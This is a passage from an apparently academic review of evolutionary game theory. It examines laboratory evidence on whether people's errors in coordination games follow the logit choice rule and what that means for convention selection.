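Both families of games have a potential function. Little work exists on waiting times in games without one, and research from 2024 to 2026 does not appear to have filled the gap. The drift criterion of Ellison and colleagues does not require a potential, but it cannot show that a majority quickly adopts a convention if another convention risk-dominates it. When the population is split equally between the two, the risk-dominant strategy has the higher payoff, so revising players choose the other less than half the time. In the operating systems game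 with benefits of 8, 7 and 6, each of the three systems is risk-dominated by another, so none meets the criterion at any β.

Noise that makes the population move quickly can also take it away from the convention selected as mistakes vanish. In the 10–13–6 game, the logit rule selects convention 2 in that limit, although strategy 1 risk-dominates it. At β = 0.3, average behavior still has a rest point with about 80% of agents on strategy 2. At β = 0.2, that rest point no longer exists, and a large population that starts at convention 2 drifts to a mixture of about 45% on strategy 1, 25% on strategy 2 and 30% on strategy 3.

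## Do people make mistakes as the logit rule says?

The results so far assume that agents follow the logit rule. Under this rule, mistakes become exponentially rarer as the payoff loss they cause increases, and their probability does not depend on an agent's current strategy or on any wish to bring about a different convention. Experimenters can test this assumption in a laboratory, where they set the payoffs and can therefore calculate the loss from each mistake.

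Most of the evidence comes from three experiments. *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games* (Mäs and Nax, 2016) analyzes choices on small networks, and *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions* (Mäs and Helbing, 2020) describes the design. Twenty people occupy positions on a circle, each linked to four others, and all choose red or blue at the same time. A player earns 1 unit for every neighbor who chose the same color, plus a bonus for choosing her favorite, which is red for half the players and blue for the others. The bonus is 1 unit in some sessions and 3 in others.

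*An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics* (Lim and Neary, 2016) uses a game in which 20 people choose between strategies a and b, and each plays against all the others. Group A earns more if everyone plays a, and group B earns more if everyone plays b. In a third equilibrium, each group plays its favorite. Lim and Neary ran three versions of the game, with different group sizes and payoffs, and four sessions of each version.

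Hwang and colleagues tested the contract game with five contracts and ten people on each side. In each round, each subject had a 90% chance of being allowed to revise her choice, or 50% in two of the five sessions. Subjects knew their own payoffs but not the other side's.

| Experiment | Strategies | Subjects | Rounds | Best replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mäs and Helbing | 2 | 260 | 150 | 96% |
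| Lim and Neary | 2 | 240 | 200 | 92% |
| Hwang and colleagues | 5 | 100 | 200 | over 90% |

A best reply here means the best choice if everyone else repeats their choice from the previous round. The designs encouraged subjects to choose this way, because subjects saw little except the previous round's choices and, in the second and third experiments, had only ten seconds to decide in most rounds.

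### Costlier mistakes

Mäs and Nax found that people made mistakes less often when a mistake lost them more. Mäs and Helbing fitted the logit rule to the same choices and estimated β at 1.5 per unit of payoff, with a standard error of 0.02. (A unit was worth 2 Swiss francs in the three rounds that counted for payment.) At this β, a player errs 18% of the time when a mistake loses 1 unit, 1.1% when it loses 3 and 0.06% when it loses 5.

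The fitted curve is better evidence that error rates depend on the payoff lost than that they fall exponentially with it. Error rates of 0.06% and 0.6% look almost the same on a graph of choice shares, but a tenfold difference at each step of an escape compounds into a very large difference in the escape's probability.

The logit rule also predicted how whole groups behaved in the first network that Mäs and Helbing studied, where each player had two neighbors of each type. If everyone plays her favorite color and the bonus is 1, two mistakes can set off a chain of best replies that turns the whole circle one color. All three groups with this bonus soon settled on a single color. With a bonus of 3, a few mistakes do not spread, and all three groups stayed divided for 150 rounds. Rare uniform mistakes would probably have produced the same outcomes, so the results support noisy best replies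 in general rather than the logit rule in particular.

Lim and Neary found less support for the logit rule. They estimated how the probability of a mistake varied with the payoff of the best reply and the payoff of the other strategy, controlling for the subject's group, the round and whether she had made a mistake in the previous round. Under the logit rule, mistakes should become rarer as the best reply's payoff rises and more common as the other strategy's payoff rises. Over all sessions, mistakes became rarer as the best reply's payoff rose, but the other strategy's payoff had no significant effect. None of the 12 sessions had statistically significant effects of both payoffs in the directions the logit rule requires.

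This is a weak test, because the two payoffs are closely linked. In the first version of the game, each additional person who chooses a raises group A's payoff from a by 3 points and lowers its payoff from b by 2.3. For a given group and best reply, the two payoffs therefore change in a fixed ratio. The regression can separate their effects only by comparing different groups or best replies, and people's preferences between the conventions also differ across these comparisons.

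### The size of β

Hwang and colleagues also found that costlier mistakes were rarer, in all five sessions. Their estimates correspond to a β between 0.0031 and 0.0060 per token, where a token was worth one Hong Kong dollar. By these estimates, raising the loss from a mistake by 100 tokens, about what subjects earned per round on average, makes the mistake only 27% to 45% less likely.

Such a low β cannot explain why mistakes were rare. If a best reply pays 100 tokens and four alternatives pay nothing, the logit rule with β = 0.006 predicts a best reply only 31% of the time. A rate of 90% would require a β of about 0.036. The regression avoids this conflict by giving each subject a separate basic error rate. A low error rate that depends weakly on the payoff lost therefore fits the results better than the logit rule with a single β.

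β also does not appear to be a fixed trait. In both this experiment and Lim and Neary's, mistakes became rarer as the sessions went on. Frydman and Nunnari (2025), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, show that behavior also depends on the other games people might have faced. Their subjects coordinated more often when the experimenters drew payoffs from a narrower range. Frydman and Nunnari attribute nearly half of the variability in behavior to cognitive noise, which in their model depends on how people use limited mental resources. A β estimated in one setting may therefore not apply in another.

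The uncertainty about β matters for how long selection takes. On the networks with a bonus of 1, a player at the convention she likes less loses 3 units by deviating, so the fitted rule implies an error rate of 1.1%. If that rate held in a large population where everyone interacts with everyone, Kreindler and Young's condition would guarantee fast selection only for an innovation more than six times as good as the status quo. But in the first version of Lim and Neary's game, subjects erred 16% to 21% of the time when the best reply was the strategy they liked less, and at such rates the condition would guarantee fast selection for an innovation with any advantage over the status quo.

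### Mistakes with a direction

In that version, when a was the best reply, group A erred in 2.25% of choices and group B in 20.85%. Lim and Neary interpret such differences as evidence that people err toward the convention they prefer. But people who dislike a convention also earn less there, so they lose less by deviating. At convention a, a member of group A loses 57 points by making a mistake, while a member of group B loses 33. The logit rule therefore also predicts that group B will err more often.

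To estimate roughly how much of the difference the losses can explain, we assume that everyone else follows the convention and choose β to match the error rate of the group that prefers it. The table compares the resulting logit prediction for the other group with its observed error rate.

| Version and best reply | Group that prefers it | Other group, predicted | Other group, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
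| 1, a | 2.25% | 10% | 20.85% |
| 1, b | 9.39% | 19% | 15.76% |
| 2, a | 1.38% | 11% | 18.39% |
| 2, b | 4.77% | 15% | 78.57% |
| 3, a | 6.54% | 29% | 34.75% |
| 3, b | 1.47% | 10% | 12.63% |

The other group erred more often than predicted in five of the six cases, although the gap is small in two of them. The calculation is only approximate, because some choices were made at mixed states, where mistakes reduced payoffs less. The 78.57% error rate is too high for any theory that assumes mistakes are rare. In the second version, members of group A mostly kept playing a when b was the best reply, and the population eventually settled on a.

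The contract game gives better evidence about the direction of mistakes. All of an agent's possible mistakes at a convention reduce the agent's payoff equally there, so the logit rule predicts that they are equally likely. Hwang and colleagues found that 844 of 1,012 mistakes (83%) were demands for at least as much as the best reply would give. For subjects whose best reply was the middle contract, the rule implies that half of the mistakes would be demands for more. The actual share was 94% on one side of the market and 41% on the other, though the second figure comes from only 59 mistakes. In four of six such comparisons, the share of intentional mistakes was significantly higher than equal likelihood implies.

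Some of this excess may still reflect payoffs. Away from a convention, a higher demand pays more if someone on the other side accepts it, so some higher demands are more likely under the logit rule. This explanation would be easier to assess if subjects had faced the same choices with all opponents at one convention.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the egalitarian solution is the most likely long-run outcome of the four they consider. This conclusion holds only if the other 168 mistakes vanish at a faster exponential rate, which the experiment could not show because it did not vary β. Of the five sessions, three ended at the Nash solution, one at the egalitarian solution and one at the contract closest to both the Kalai–Smorodinsky and Logit bargaining solutions. In three pilot sessions where subjects could see the other side's payoffs, all groups reached the egalitarian convention within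 a few rounds, perhaps because they already held a norm of equal division.

### Habit, foresight and imitation

The logit rule implies that a person who has just erred is no more likely to err again than anyone else in the same situation. In Lim and Neary's experiment, subjects who had erred in the previous round erred again about half the time, compared with 3% to 4% for those who had played a best reply. Some subjects said in exit surveys that they had deviated to signal their unhappiness with the current outcome.

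Even without any habit, people who erred last round could be more likely to err again, because they are more likely to be careless in general. Mäs and Nax found such differences between people but little evidence that mistakes cluster in time. They also found that error rates vary with past payoffs in ways that suggest trial and error, which the logit rule leaves out.

People's tendency to repeat mistakes need not by itself change the resistance of a direct escape from a convention. On the path of least resistance, each agent who errs does not revise again before the convention breaks down, so only that agent's first mistake adds to the resistance. Persistent signaling is a greater problem for the theory, because people who signal are trying to influence later choices and not only responding to the current state.

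In their second network, Mäs and Helbing linked players only to people with the other favorite color. If everyone starts with her favorite, each player's best reply is to switch, but all her neighbors switch too, so the group alternates between two mismatched states. With a bonus of 1, the logit rule at β = 1.5 predicts that this continues for the whole experiment. Instead, all three groups quickly coordinated on one color. Players apparently recognized the pattern and looked ahead, rather than assuming that their neighbors would repeat their last choices. With a bonus of 3, the four groups also stopped alternating much sooner than the rule predicts.

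These groups revised simultaneously, which made alternation possible, so the result does not directly contradict the model in which one agent revises at a time. In *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games*, Frey, Corten and Buskens (2012) found that people's responses to mistakes at an established convention challenge the idea that noise favors the risk-dominant convention. Their experienced subjects coordinated on the convention with the highest payoff, even though it was risk-dominated.

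Imitation is harder to judge from the three main experiments. Players could not see what others earned, so they could not copy the most successful person. A high share of best replies therefore does not show that people would ignore others' payoffs if they could see them. Newton cites other experiments in which people combined best replies with imitation.

### More than two strategies

With two strategies, a player who makes a mistake can only choose the other strategy, so data from such games can show how often people err at a given loss, but not how they divide their mistakes among several alternatives. The theory for many strategies depends on that division. In the operating systems game, for example, the stable convention depends on how much more often Windows users try OSX than Linux.

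Data from two-strategy games also cannot test whether a mistake's cost is independent of the strategy an agent leaves, as the proof of the exit theorem requires. They cannot show whether a third strategy's payoff affects the relative odds of choosing the other two, as it does under probit choice.

In one population with two strategies and linear payoffs, uniform mistakes and the logit rule select the same convention. They can select different conventions in Lim and Neary's game because its two groups have different payoffs. In the third version of the game, where uniform mistakes select a and the logit rule selects b, play settled on a. In the other two versions, it settled on the convention that both rules select. But 200 rounds are too few to establish a long-run distribution, even though play moved between basins of attraction at least five times in every session.

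The five-contract experiment shows how people choose among several mistakes, but at a convention every mistake loses the same amount. A sharper test would use a game with unequal losses, such as the earlier one with coordination payoffs of 10, 13 and 6. At convention 1, switching to strategy 2 loses 10 and switching to strategy 3 loses 5. If mistakes were uniform, both switches would be equally common. Under the logit rule, switches to strategy 3 would be exp(5β) times as common as switches to strategy 2. People who err toward a convention they prefer would switch to strategy 2, because convention 2 pays 13 and convention 3 only 6.
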